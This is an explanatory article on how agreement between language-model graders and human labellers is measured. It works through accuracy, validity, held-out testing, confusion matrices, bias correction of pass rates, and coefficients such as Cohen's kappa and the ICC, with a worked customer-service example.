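# Agreement between model graders and human labellers: how it is measured, and which questions people answer consistently

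## What it means for a model grader to agree with people

A model grader is a language model that scores or labels the outputs of other models. Much of the literature calls it an LLM (large language model) judge. Some developers train a model for the task, while others prompt a general-purpose one. The grader receives an output and a description of what to look for, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. It returns a verdict, such as a yes or no, a score, or a choice between two outputs, often with an explanation. Language models also label text that people wrote. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) calls that work "LLM-as-annotator" and reserves "LLM-as-evaluator" for judging other models' outputs.

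People use model graders because expert time is expensive. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) list the cost of human grading among the main bottlenecks in evaluating language models. Ordinary programs are cheaper still, and they work well when a correct answer has a fixed form, but not when it can take many forms. For example, a program that searches a reply for "14 March" will fail a reply that gives the same deadline as "two weeks from today".

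Medical benchmarks use graders on a large scale. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) describes the usual method, in which physicians write weighted criteria once and a model applies them to every answer. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, works this way. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the same method to 3,474 of the AI-written overviews that Google shows with its search results, which required the grader to check 41,180 criteria, each in a separate request.

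In safety evaluation, the grader looks for bad behaviour. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, uses one model to simulate scenarios for the model being tested and another to score the transcripts for misaligned behaviour, such as deception. Anthropic has used it in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

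Graders also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that earned more. A grader can score answers that no program can check. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a grader scores each output from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the average has nine times the weight of a rule-based check in the reward. The model can then learn the grader's mistakes. It is unsettled how much grader error the training can tolerate. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, while *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the grader changed the trained model even when the written grading instructions stayed the same.

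Each of these verdicts replaces a person's judgement, but nothing in the verdict shows whether it is a good replacement. A grader can give a bad answer 4 out of 5 as readily as a good one. Its explanation is little help, because language models' outputs often look plausible even when they are wrong (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore advises teams to calibrate model graders closely against human experts, which is harder when the experts disagree, as they often do.

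### One reply, two criteria

Suppose an online shop answers its customers with a language model. A customer writes that their new kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks how long they have to return it. The model replies: "Thanks for getting in touch. You can return the kettle for a full refund until 14 March. The link is in your order confirmation. If it gives you any trouble, write back and we'll sort it out."

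The shop asks three labellers, Ana, Ben and Carla, to judge the reply. Labellers are people who assign labels to outputs, and are also called "annotators" or "human raters". A model grader judges the same reply, which makes four raters in all. Each rater judges the reply on two criteria, or single properties: "states the refund deadline" and "has a warm tone". The criteria and the written instructions for applying them form the shop's rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a rubric of yes-or-no criteria "atomic". An "analytic" rubric scores several dimensions separately, and a "holistic" one gives a single overall judgement.

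On the deadline, all four raters answer yes. The date is there, and anyone who looks will find it.

The labellers disagree about whether the tone is warm. Ana answers yes because the reply opens with thanks, and Carla answers yes because it offers further help. Ben answers no because the customer received a broken kettle and the shop never apologised. The grader also answers no. The labellers all understood the reply, but they have different ideas of what a warm reply needs.

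The grader got the tone wrong if its answer differs from the reference label, the label the shop treats as correct. If the shop uses the majority answer of its labellers, the reference label is yes and the grader made an error, even though Ben gave the same answer. If a colleague with Ben's taste had replaced Carla, the majority would have been no, and the same verdict would have counted as correct.

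### Four questions that people merge

Someone who asks whether a grader agrees with people may have any of four things in mind.

Accuracy is how often the grader's verdicts match the reference labels. If the reference is the majority label, the shop's grader is right about the deadline and wrong about the tone.

Inter-rater agreement is how closely different raters' labels match when they judge the same items. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Cohen's kappa and related coefficients correct for matches that would arise by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, explain that researchers look for agreement among independent raters as evidence that the labels reflect something about the items that other people would see too, rather than the quirks of whoever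 did the labelling. The raters have to work separately because, as Krippendorff warns in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, raters who settle their doubts by consensus produce deceptively high agreement.

Self-consistency is how often a rater gives the same item the same label on two occasions. A rater can be perfectly self-consistent and still disagree with everyone else.

Validity is a matter of meaning: do the labels measure the property that the shop wants to know about?

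Krippendorff, writing about the coding of texts in social research, ranks three of these by their strength as evidence: self-consistency is the weakest, agreement between independent raters is stronger, and a match with a trusted standard is the strongest, but trusted standards rarely exist. The shop has one for refund deadlines, its own returns policy, but for warmth it has only the opinions of people like Ana, Ben and Carla. Any figure for the grader's accuracy on tone is therefore only as trustworthy as their labels.

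Reliability is a related term that covers noise from every source. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from the raters or chance. If the shop scored a hundred replies for warmth, and most of the variation came from which rater scored which reply, reliability would be low. It falls when raters differ from one another and when a single rater is inconsistent. Chehbouni and colleagues associate random error with reliability and systematic error with validity. A labeller who counts every apology as warm, even a grudging one, makes a systematic error and can do so consistently.

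A small example shows how much the four answers can differ. The shop takes four replies, starting with the one about the kettle, and asks every rater about the tone of each, then asks again a week later. Every rater gives the same answers both times.

| What the reply contains | Ana | Ben | Carla | Majority | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks, offer of help | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
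| Apology, exclamation mark | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Thanks, apology | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Apology, offer of help, exclamation mark | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The grader is perfectly self-consistent, so a shop that checked only whether it repeats its verdicts would find no problem. Every other measure fails. The three labellers never all agree, and the grader matches the majority on one reply in four. Its verdicts are also not valid, because they track exclamation marks, which is not what anyone at the shop meant by warmth. The majority label is questionable too, because it blends Ana's liking for thanks, Ben's for apologies and Carla's for offers of help, rather than reflecting a single idea of warmth.

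The reverse failure is harder to notice. Suppose the shop's policy actually allows returns until 21 March. The labellers and the grader see only the reply, so they all mark it as stating the deadline, and would do so again next week. Accuracy, inter-rater agreement and self-consistency are all perfect. But the shop wanted to know whether its customers learn the right date, and the labels can't measure that unless someone checks the reply against the policy.

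Whether a reply is warm can't be checked against a policy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that abstract concepts have no directly observable labels on which everyone agrees. They recommend debating what a concept means separately from whether the instructions and questions capture that meaning. If the shop defined a warm reply as one that thanks the customer, apologises for the fault and offers help, Ana, Ben and Carla would probably agree on nearly every reply. Someone could still object that a template with all three phrases reads as cold, and more careful labelling would not answer that objection, because it concerns the definition. Chehbouni and colleagues raise a similar concern about human labels in general: if the labels do not capture the intended property, a grader's close match with them is poor evidence that the grader does.

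### Kinds of label

A yes or a no is only one way to record a judgement. Four forms are common, and each of them leaves something out.

| Kind of label | Question to the rater | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Does the reply have a warm tone? | How warm it is |
| Ordinal score | How warm is the tone, from 1 (cold) to 5 (very warm)? | Whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5 |
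| Pairwise choice | Which of these two replies is warmer? | Whether either of them is warm, and by how much they differ |
| Free numeric score | How warm is the tone, from 0 to 100? | What a 60 means, and whether two raters mean the same by it |

HealthBench's grader gives a binary label for whether an answer meets a criterion. The 1-to-5 scores in *Qwen-AgentWorld* are ordinal. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) includes a typical prompt for a free numeric score, in which the grader rates how well an answer aligns with human values on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt describes only the two ends of the scale and leaves the difference between a 60 and a 70 to the grader.

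A pointwise score rates one output on its own. A pairwise comparison needs two outputs, and Dev and colleagues note that some open-ended work has no second one.

Developers can convert a score into a yes or no, but they can't recover the score from that answer. Bloom, another of Anthropic's safety evaluation tools, has a judge model score each transcript from 0 to 10 for the presence of some behaviour. Its headline figure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, so it counts a 7 the same as a 10 but differently from a 6.

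### Making one reference label out of several

The shop now has three labels for the tone of the kettle reply, but it needs a single label if it wants one figure for the grader's accuracy. The obvious way to get one is to take the majority vote, which discards the size of the split. The labellers voted three to nil on the deadline and two to one on the tone, but both are recorded as yes. There is also no majority when there are only two labellers and they disagree.

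When labellers give scores, the reference label is usually the mean. For example, Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score each response from 0 to 100 and used their average as the reference. A mean hides disagreement. Three labellers who give a reply 4, 4 and 4 for warmth produce the same reference label as three who give it 5, 5 and 2, though one of the second group found the reply rather cold. The mean also treats the steps on an ordinal scale as equal, though the scale only gives their order.

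In adjudication, someone reviews the items that labellers disagreed on and settles each one. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two of the authors labelled 200 responses as safe or unsafe without seeing any automated label, then resolved their differences into one label per response. This works well for plain mistakes, such as when a labeller overlooks a date. On a question like tone, the final label may only reflect who argued better, and it doesn't show that they disagreed. A team that also wants to report inter-rater agreement has to calculate it from the labels from before the discussion.

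The shop could also leave the labels unmerged and compare the grader with each labeller. *Does the Citation Matter?* tested its grader this way, against every physician's grade for each answer. With this method, disagreements between labellers lower the grader's score, because when Ana says yes and Ben says no, no verdict can match both. Even an ideal grader would score below full marks on such replies, and the best score it could get is called the human ceiling.

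## Testing a grader's accuracy on human labels it was not tuned on

Once the shop has a reference label for each reply, it can count how often its grader matches. The count means little if the shop also used those labels to build the grader. Rewriting the grader's prompt until it reproduces 100 labels shows that the prompt fits those 100, but the shop wants to know how the grader will do on next month's replies. It therefore sets aside some labels, called held-out labels, and uses them only for the test.

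### Collecting and splitting the labels

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw items from the same stream that the grader will score, ideally at random.
2. Have labellers judge them separately, without seeing each other's labels or the grader's verdicts.
3. Split the items into a development part and a test part.
4. Adjust the grader's prompt on the development part.
5. Freeze the prompt and run the grader once on the test part.

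A random sample is inefficient when one label is rare. If 2% of the shop's replies leave out the refund deadline, 200 random replies will contain about four of them, which is too few to tell whether the grader detects the omission. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looks for risk factors for psychological harm in chatbot responses, and it used a more balanced sample for this reason. One person gave 2,959 yes-or-no labels on 644 responses, and the grader matched 92.4% of them. The researchers caution that this figure describes the sample and may not hold for responses in general.

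It also helps to decide in advance what result would be good enough, so that researchers know when to stop revising the prompt. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend setting a target that suits the intended use of the labels.

Related items should all go on the same side of the split. Suppose the shop collects five replies to the kettle email, each from a different model. If three land in the development part and two in the test part, the prompt may gain a line about cracked lids that helps on the test part but not on other emails. *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of omissions in hospital summaries, splits 5,000 admissions by patient, so that no patient's records appear in two parts. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* keeps all the responses from one test case together.

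### Why revising a prompt uses up the labels

The developer makes each revision in response to particular items. For example, the shop sees its grader fail a reply that gives the deadline as "two weeks from today" and adds a line about relative dates, which will probably help with other replies too. Another new line may help with only one odd reply, or it may have no effect while a few verdicts happen to become correct. The developer keeps any change that is followed by a higher score, so lucky changes accumulate along with useful ones.

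Luck alone can raise the best prompt's score well above its true accuracy. Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts on 50 replies, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 90%, then drop back to about 80% on new replies.

A small development set can also hide differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether evidence supports a claim each got 16 of 24 development items right, but their scores differed by 8 points on 120 held-out items. The paper recommends choosing between prompts on one set of labels and keeping another for the final test. When there are many prompts to compare, this makes three sets, including the one used to develop the prompts.

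*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) contains a likely example of overfitting. Its graders scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully a model had turned structured facts into sentences. The researchers revised the grading prompt using 540 human labels, running each version with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, and then tested the final prompt on 108 held-out items. DeepSeek's weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for ordinal scores, fell from 0.555 to 0.350. Its exact matches fell from 54.8% to 48.1%, a drop that could be chance with so few items. But exact matches rose by 3 to 6 percentage points for four other grader set-ups using the same prompt, so the held-out items were not much harder, and overfitting to DeepSeek's own mistakes is the likelier explanation.

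If a team revises the grader's prompt because of a poor test result, the test items become development items, and the team needs new human-labelled items for the next test.

### Which way the errors run

A yes-or-no grader can make two kinds of mistake, and a confusion matrix counts them separately. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. The researchers collected questions about fire-safety law that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official replies. GPT-4o both answered the questions and graded the answers, passing or failing each one by comparing it with the official reply. Two of the researchers also rated answers, and agreed closely with each other.

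| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 61.2% (true positives) | 0.9% (false positives) | 62.1% |
| Grader fails | 10.8% (false negatives) | 27.1% (true negatives) | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The usual measures all come from these four cells. In the formulas, TP stands for true positives, FP for false positives, and so on.

| Measure | What it tells | Formula | Value here |
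|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers on which the grader matches people | (TP + TN) / all | 88.3% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Of the answers people pass, the share the grader passes | TP / (TP + FN) | 85.0% |
| Specificity | Of the answers people fail, the share the grader fails | TN / (TN + FP) | 96.8% |
| Precision | Of the answers the grader passes, the share people pass | TP / (TP + FP) | 98.6% |
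| F1 | Precision and sensitivity combined (their harmonic mean) | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 91.3% |

F1 ignores true negatives, so it depends on which label counts as positive. If "fail" were the positive label here, F1 would be 82.2%.

The grader was 88.3% accurate, but it passed only 62.1% of the answers, while people passed 72.0%. Relying on it would therefore understate the model's pass rate by 9.9 points. Nearly all of its mistakes were failing answers that people had passed. Chae and colleagues found that it often failed a correct answer when the official reply was short and the model's answer went into more detail. The rarer false passes were generic answers that left out something specific, such as the ministry responsible.

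Other graders find a fault more often than people do. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a grader checked 299 responses for inappropriate agreement with the user. It matched the human majority on 92% of them, and in all 24 disagreements the grader found inappropriate agreement where most people did not. The grader found it in 52% of responses, and the human majority found it in 44%.

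False positives and false negatives can cancel out when a grader is used to estimate an overall rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a grader with 8 false positives and 16 false negatives whose estimate of the rate was only 4 points off. That is good enough for estimating a rate, but all 24 errors still affect anyone who acts on single verdicts.

Accuracy doesn't show any of this, because if the 0.9% and the 10.8% in the statute table were swapped, accuracy and F1 would stay the same but the grader would overstate the model's score by 9.9 points. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, point out that chance-corrected coefficients have the same limitation, and recommend publishing the confusion matrix, or at least precision and recall.

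Their paper also shows how accuracy misleads when one label is rare. Suppose people mark 10 of 100 items as positive. A grader that marks every item negative is 90% accurate. A grader that finds five of the positives and raises no false alarms is 95% accurate, though it misses half the positives.

### How many labels a test needs

These figures are estimates from a sample, so a different sample could give different figures. For a share p measured on n independent items, the 95% confidence interval is about p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 88% agreement, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 100 items and 3 with 400, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

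Estimates of sensitivity and specificity are less certain than estimates of accuracy, because each uses only some of the items. If a team labelled 100 answers with the same split as the statute table, people would fail 28 of them, and a specificity of about 97% would mean the grader wrongly passed one of those 28. The 95% interval around 27 out of 28 runs from roughly 82% to 99%. A team that cares about false passes therefore has to collect enough answers that people fail to estimate how often the grader passes them.

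### Correcting a measured pass rate

If the two error rates are known, they can be used to undo the bias. Suppose the statute grader scores a new model and passes 70% of its answers. Call the pass rate that people would have given θ. The grader passes 85% of the answers that people would pass and 3.2% of those they would fail, so

0.70 = 0.85 × θ + 0.032 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives about 0.82, so people would have passed some 82% of the answers. The general formula is

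true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for model graders. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the human labels.

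The size of the bias depends on the true pass rate, so a strict grader does not lower every score by the same amount. Chae and colleagues report that the grader passed 24.5% of GPT-4o's answers when the model had no documents to consult, and 59.0% when it had the right ones. Correcting for the error rates above gives about 26% and 68%. The grader therefore understated the benefit of the documents, showing a gain of about 34 points instead of 42.

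With other error rates, the bias can change direction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which overstates any true pass rate below 75% and understates any above it. For the statute grader, the change happens at about 18%, so it understates the pass rate of any model good enough to use.

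Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and they used a random tenth of the human votes to estimate its error rates. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models they tried.

The correction also shows how uncertain the result is. Suppose the statute grader's error rates came from 100 labelled answers, and it then scored 1,000 answers from the new model. The raw score of 70% would have a margin of 3 points either way, which reflects only the sampling of the 1,000 answers and leaves the corrected figure of 82% outside the range. The formula from Lee and colleagues also includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity, which gives a margin of about 9 points around 82%. Errors in the estimates grow as J shrinks, because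 the formula divides by J. With very few labels, the correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three human labels for estimating specificity on one film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The shop could instead spend its 100 labels on the new model's answers and ignore the grader. If people passed 82% of them, the margin of error would be about 8 points, slightly smaller than the corrected estimate's. Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 0.85 before the correction can beat direct labelling, even with unlimited grader verdicts. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. The correction saves labour mainly when one set of labels can be reused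 for many models.

### When the error rates do not carry over

Reusing the labels in this way assumes that the grader is as sensitive and as specific on the new model's answers as on the old one's. This assumption can hold even if the new model is better or worse overall. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by changing the share of good answers in the labelled set but not in the test set. The corrected estimates stayed within 0.7 points of the truth on average, while the paper's own method, which needs the two sets to be similar, was off by as much as 14 points.

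The correction can be wrong when the new answers differ in kind from the labelled ones. The statute grader tended to fail correct answers that included more than the official reply, so it would probably fail more of a wordier model's correct answers. If its sensitivity on those answers were 0.75 instead of 0.85, an observed pass rate of 70% would mean a true rate of 93%, but the correction would still give 82%.

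Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case when comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions with a known answer key. The graders saw each model's reasoning with its final answer removed, and judged whether the reasoning led to the right option. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate by the answer key. But the grader Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's, so its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the error rates measured on Qwen, the gap grew to 33 points, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49.

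The correction could only make things worse here. When it uses the same error rates for two models, it divides the difference between their raw pass rates by J, which makes the gap larger without changing which model is ahead. If the grader has ranked the two models in the wrong order, the corrected pass rates will keep that order and show a larger gap.

Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoids assuming that they are the same, but here it gave an interval from −64 to +53 points because J for Gemma was only 0.09. A method called PPI++ did better. It takes the share of a model's answers that people passed in a labelled sample and adjusts it based on how the grader's pass rate on the remaining answers differs from its pass rate on that sample. The adjustment is smaller when the grader is worse. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5, and it needs new human labels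 for every model.

Fiedler recommends checking how much J differs between the models before sharing a correction. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing one, but a small difference is little evidence that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the two models performed almost equally well and the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

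Scores from 1 to 5 have the same weakness. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models are less faithful to the facts they receive when those facts are false. The penalty for false facts was 0.18 points by DeepSeek's scores and 0.05 by those of Kimi K3, the grader they trusted more. But Kimi's scores were higher than the human labels by 0.35 points when the facts were true and by 0.16 when they were false. The gap between those two errors, 0.19 points, is several times larger than the penalty measured with Kimi's scores.

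Reports of grader-based results seldom include enough information to catch such problems. Lee and colleagues note that most give a raw pass rate with no interval. Fiedler asks researchers to say whether they corrected the pass rate and whose answers were labelled, and to report sensitivity and specificity, each with an interval. When those numbers are poor, he advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method that gives the most favourable estimate.

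### Items with several criteria

Most rubrics have more than one criterion, so each item produces several verdicts. If the shop judges 100 replies on ten criteria each, it has 1,000 verdicts, and at 88% agreement the formula for independent items gives a margin of 2 points. But the verdicts on one reply are related, because a grader that misreads the reply may get several criteria wrong at once. If all ten verdicts on a reply were always right or wrong together, the shop would effectively have 100 observations, and the margin would be 6 points. The actual margin is usually between 2 and 6 points.

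A bootstrap can estimate the margin of error without any assumption about how strongly the verdicts are related. The shop draws 100 replies at random from its 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a reply is drawn, all ten of its verdicts are included. The shop calculates the agreement, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of results. Resampling the 1,000 verdicts one by one would separate verdicts on the same reply and give a margin that is too narrow.

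The same reasoning applies to other kinds of grouping. Kochelka and colleagues resampled their source facts 10,000 times and kept all sentences from the same facts together. When Fiedler compared two models, he resampled questions and kept both models' answers to each question together.

When there are several criteria, the shop can also pool all the verdicts and calculate a single agreement figure, or calculate one for each criterion and average them. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with two criteria and Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People mark the first criterion as met in 80% of items, and the grader's kappa is 0.9. They mark the second as met in only 5%, and the grader's kappa is 0.2. The average is 0.55, but the pooled figure is near 0.85 because almost all the "met" labels belong to the first criterion. Someone who read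 only the pooled figure would not know that the grader does little better than chance on the second.

A grader with high overall accuracy can still be weak on a particular criterion. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, overall accuracy was 92.4%, but accuracy on individual risk factors ranged from 83.1% to 98.9%.

The shop might also combine the ten verdicts into one, passing a reply only if it meets every criterion. If the grader recognises a met criterion 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will pass only 60% of the replies that deserve to pass. Which figure matters depends on how the shop uses the verdicts. If it blocks replies that fail any criterion, the 60% matters because customers won't receive the other 40% of good replies. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting all three figures for any rubric with more than a handful of criteria.

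### Ties and "cannot assess"

In a pairwise comparison, people may find two replies equally good. Suppose labellers call 20 of 100 pairs a tie, and the grader, which always has to pick a winner, matches them on 68 of the other 80. Dropping the ties gives an accuracy of 85%, counting them as errors gives 68%, and giving half a point for each gives 78%. All three methods are reasonable, but a reader can't compare the grader with others without knowing which method was used.

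A similar choice arises when raters may answer "cannot assess". Perhaps the criterion is "gives the correct deadline" and the rater doesn't have the shop's returns policy. Rao and Callison-Burch work through a table of 100 judgements:

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met | Grader: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| People: not met | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| People: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

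Three treatments are common, and they give different results from the same judgements.

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items counted | Accuracy | F1 for "met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the item out | 70 | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Keep it as a third answer | 100 | 60.0% | not calculated |

Leaving out undecided items measures the grader's accuracy only where both it and the labeller gave a definite answer. A grader can raise this figure by declining to judge hard items, so the figure should be reported with the share of items that remain, which is 70% here.

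Counting "cannot assess" as "not met" keeps every item but treats a reply that gives the wrong deadline the same as one that nobody could check. It can also bias the scores of the models under evaluation. When the rater cannot tell whether a criterion is met, the model loses credit if the criterion describes something good and avoids a penalty if it describes a fault, such as "contains a false statement".

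Keeping all three answers ("met", "not met" and "cannot assess") preserves the most information, but plain accuracy then counts every mismatch equally. Confusing "met" with "not met" is usually worse than confusing either with "cannot assess", and a team that thinks so has to choose weights for the mismatches and publish them. Rao and Callison-Burch found that 24 recent papers on model graders handled ties, refusals and invalid outputs in many different ways, and almost never presented their handling as a deliberate choice.

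## Agreement coefficients and what they correct for

Two raters can agree without reading the replies. If a human labeller and a model grader each flip a coin for every reply, they will give the same label about half the time. If each says yes to a random 90% of the replies, they will agree on about 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). Raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement guessing would produce, which depends on how common each label is. Agreement coefficients subtract an estimate of this amount. They differ in how they estimate it and in whether they penalise large disagreements more than small ones.

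### Cohen's kappa

The best-known coefficient is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960 to measure agreement between two raters. Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example with 100 items.

| | Grader: yes | Grader: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| People: no | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The observed agreement, p_o, is (40 + 30) / 100 = 0.70. The expected agreement, p_e, is what the raters would reach if each kept the same totals of yes and no labels but labelled independently. People label 50% of the items yes and the grader labels 60% yes, so both would label 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of them yes and 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% no, which makes p_e 0.50.

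Perfect raters would exceed chance by 1 − p_e. Kappa is the share of that distance that the actual raters cover:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A negative kappa means that the raters agree less often than they would by labelling independently.

The correction matters most when one label is rare, as it was for the two graders tested on 100 items, 10 of which people marked positive. One grader found five of the positives and had no false positives. Its raw agreement is 0.95 and its expected agreement is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86, so its kappa is 0.64. The other grader labelled every item negative. Its raw and expected agreement are both 0.90, so its kappa is 0.

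Published studies often report only raw agreement or only kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used model graders on medical tasks. It compares 13 studies that reported raw agreement with experts (range 0.66 to 0.96, median 0.83) and 10 that reported kappa (range 0.59 to 0.88, median 0.78). The two medians come from largely different studies on different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the raw agreement was due to chance.

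One study in the review reported both a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. Together, these imply an expected agreement of about 0.51, which is what two equally common labels would give. Li and colleagues treat the gap as an effect of one rating dominating, but if the labels were yes or no, it could occur without a dominant rating, since 80% agreement on balanced labels gives a kappa of about 0.6.

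Correcting for chance doesn't help if the standard for what counts as agreement is lenient. In another study from the same review, a grader agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

### Five correlations that are one number

Researchers also report correlations, which measure whether two sets of values rise and fall together. Pearson's r measures how closely the values follow a straight line. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks. Kendall's tau-b is based on the number of item pairs the two raters put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, with an adjustment for ties.

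Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients can differ on numeric scores. If people score four replies 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the grader scores them 10, 11, 12 and 100, the order is the same, so Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both 1. Pearson's is 0.79 because the relationship between the two sets of scores is far from a straight line.

On yes-or-no labels all three are equal, as Rao and Callison-Burch show. They also equal the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient, two measures that researchers use for binary labels. In terms of the four cells of the confusion matrix, the common value is

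φ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FN)(FP + TN)(TP + FP)(FN + TN))

This is Pearson's formula applied to zeros and ones. Ranking the labels first makes no difference, because all the noes share one rank and all the yeses share another, and Pearson's r stays the same when two values are replaced by two others in the same order. Kendall's coefficient gives the same value by counting pairs of items. Both raters order a true positive and a true negative the same way, which gives TP × TN pairs, and they order a false positive and a false negative in opposite ways, which gives FP × FN pairs. All five coefficients are equal unless a rater gives every item the same label, in which case they are all undefined.

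A paper that lists several of these for yes-or-no labels is therefore reporting the same result several times. Rao and Callison-Burch classed 11 of the 24 papers in their survey as mainly about graded scores, seven as pairwise comparisons, three as yes-or-no labels, two as panels of graders and one as labels with several categories. The papers that reported several correlations mostly did so for graded scores, where the correlations can differ. CheckEval, for example, asks its grader yes-or-no questions but combines the answers into ratings before calculating correlations. The survey therefore offers little evidence that the mistake is common among these papers.

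The ratio between kappa and phi depends only on how often each rater says yes. Kappa equals phi when the two rates are equal, and is closer to zero otherwise. In the table above, where the rates are 50% and 60%, phi is 0.408 and kappa is 0.400. If people instead say yes to 50 of 100 items and the grader to only 10, all of them among the 50, phi is 0.33 and kappa is 0.20.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend using the gap between phi and kappa to measure how far the grader's positive rate differs from the human one. But the gap is not very sensitive to that difference. The grader that checked answers about fire-safety law had a pass rate about 10 points below the human one, yet its phi (0.76) and kappa (0.74) differ by only 0.02. Reporting the two rates is simpler and also shows whether the grader is too strict or too lenient.

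### Scores, near misses and constant errors

Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight that grows with the distance between the scores:

κ_w = 1 − (average weight observed) / (average weight expected if the raters scored independently)

Linear weights equal the number of points between the two scores. Quadratic weights equal the square of that number, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. The choice can change the result a great deal, so a paper should state which weights were used.

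For numeric scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which divides the variation in scores by its source:

ICC for absolute agreement = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Item variance comes from real differences between the replies. Rater variance comes from some raters being more generous overall than others, and residual variance is everything else. Another version, the ICC for consistency, leaves rater variance out of the formula. If a paper reports "the ICC" without saying which version it used, readers can't tell whether differences in raters' generosity count against agreement.

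Suppose a grader always gives one point more than a labeller does.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Grader | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The item variance is 1/3, the rater variance is 1/2, and there is no residual variance, so the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.33 / 0.83 = 0.40. The other measures range from perfect to worse than chance:

| Measure | Value |
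|---|---|
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations | 1.00 |
| ICC for consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC for absolute agreement | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.00 |
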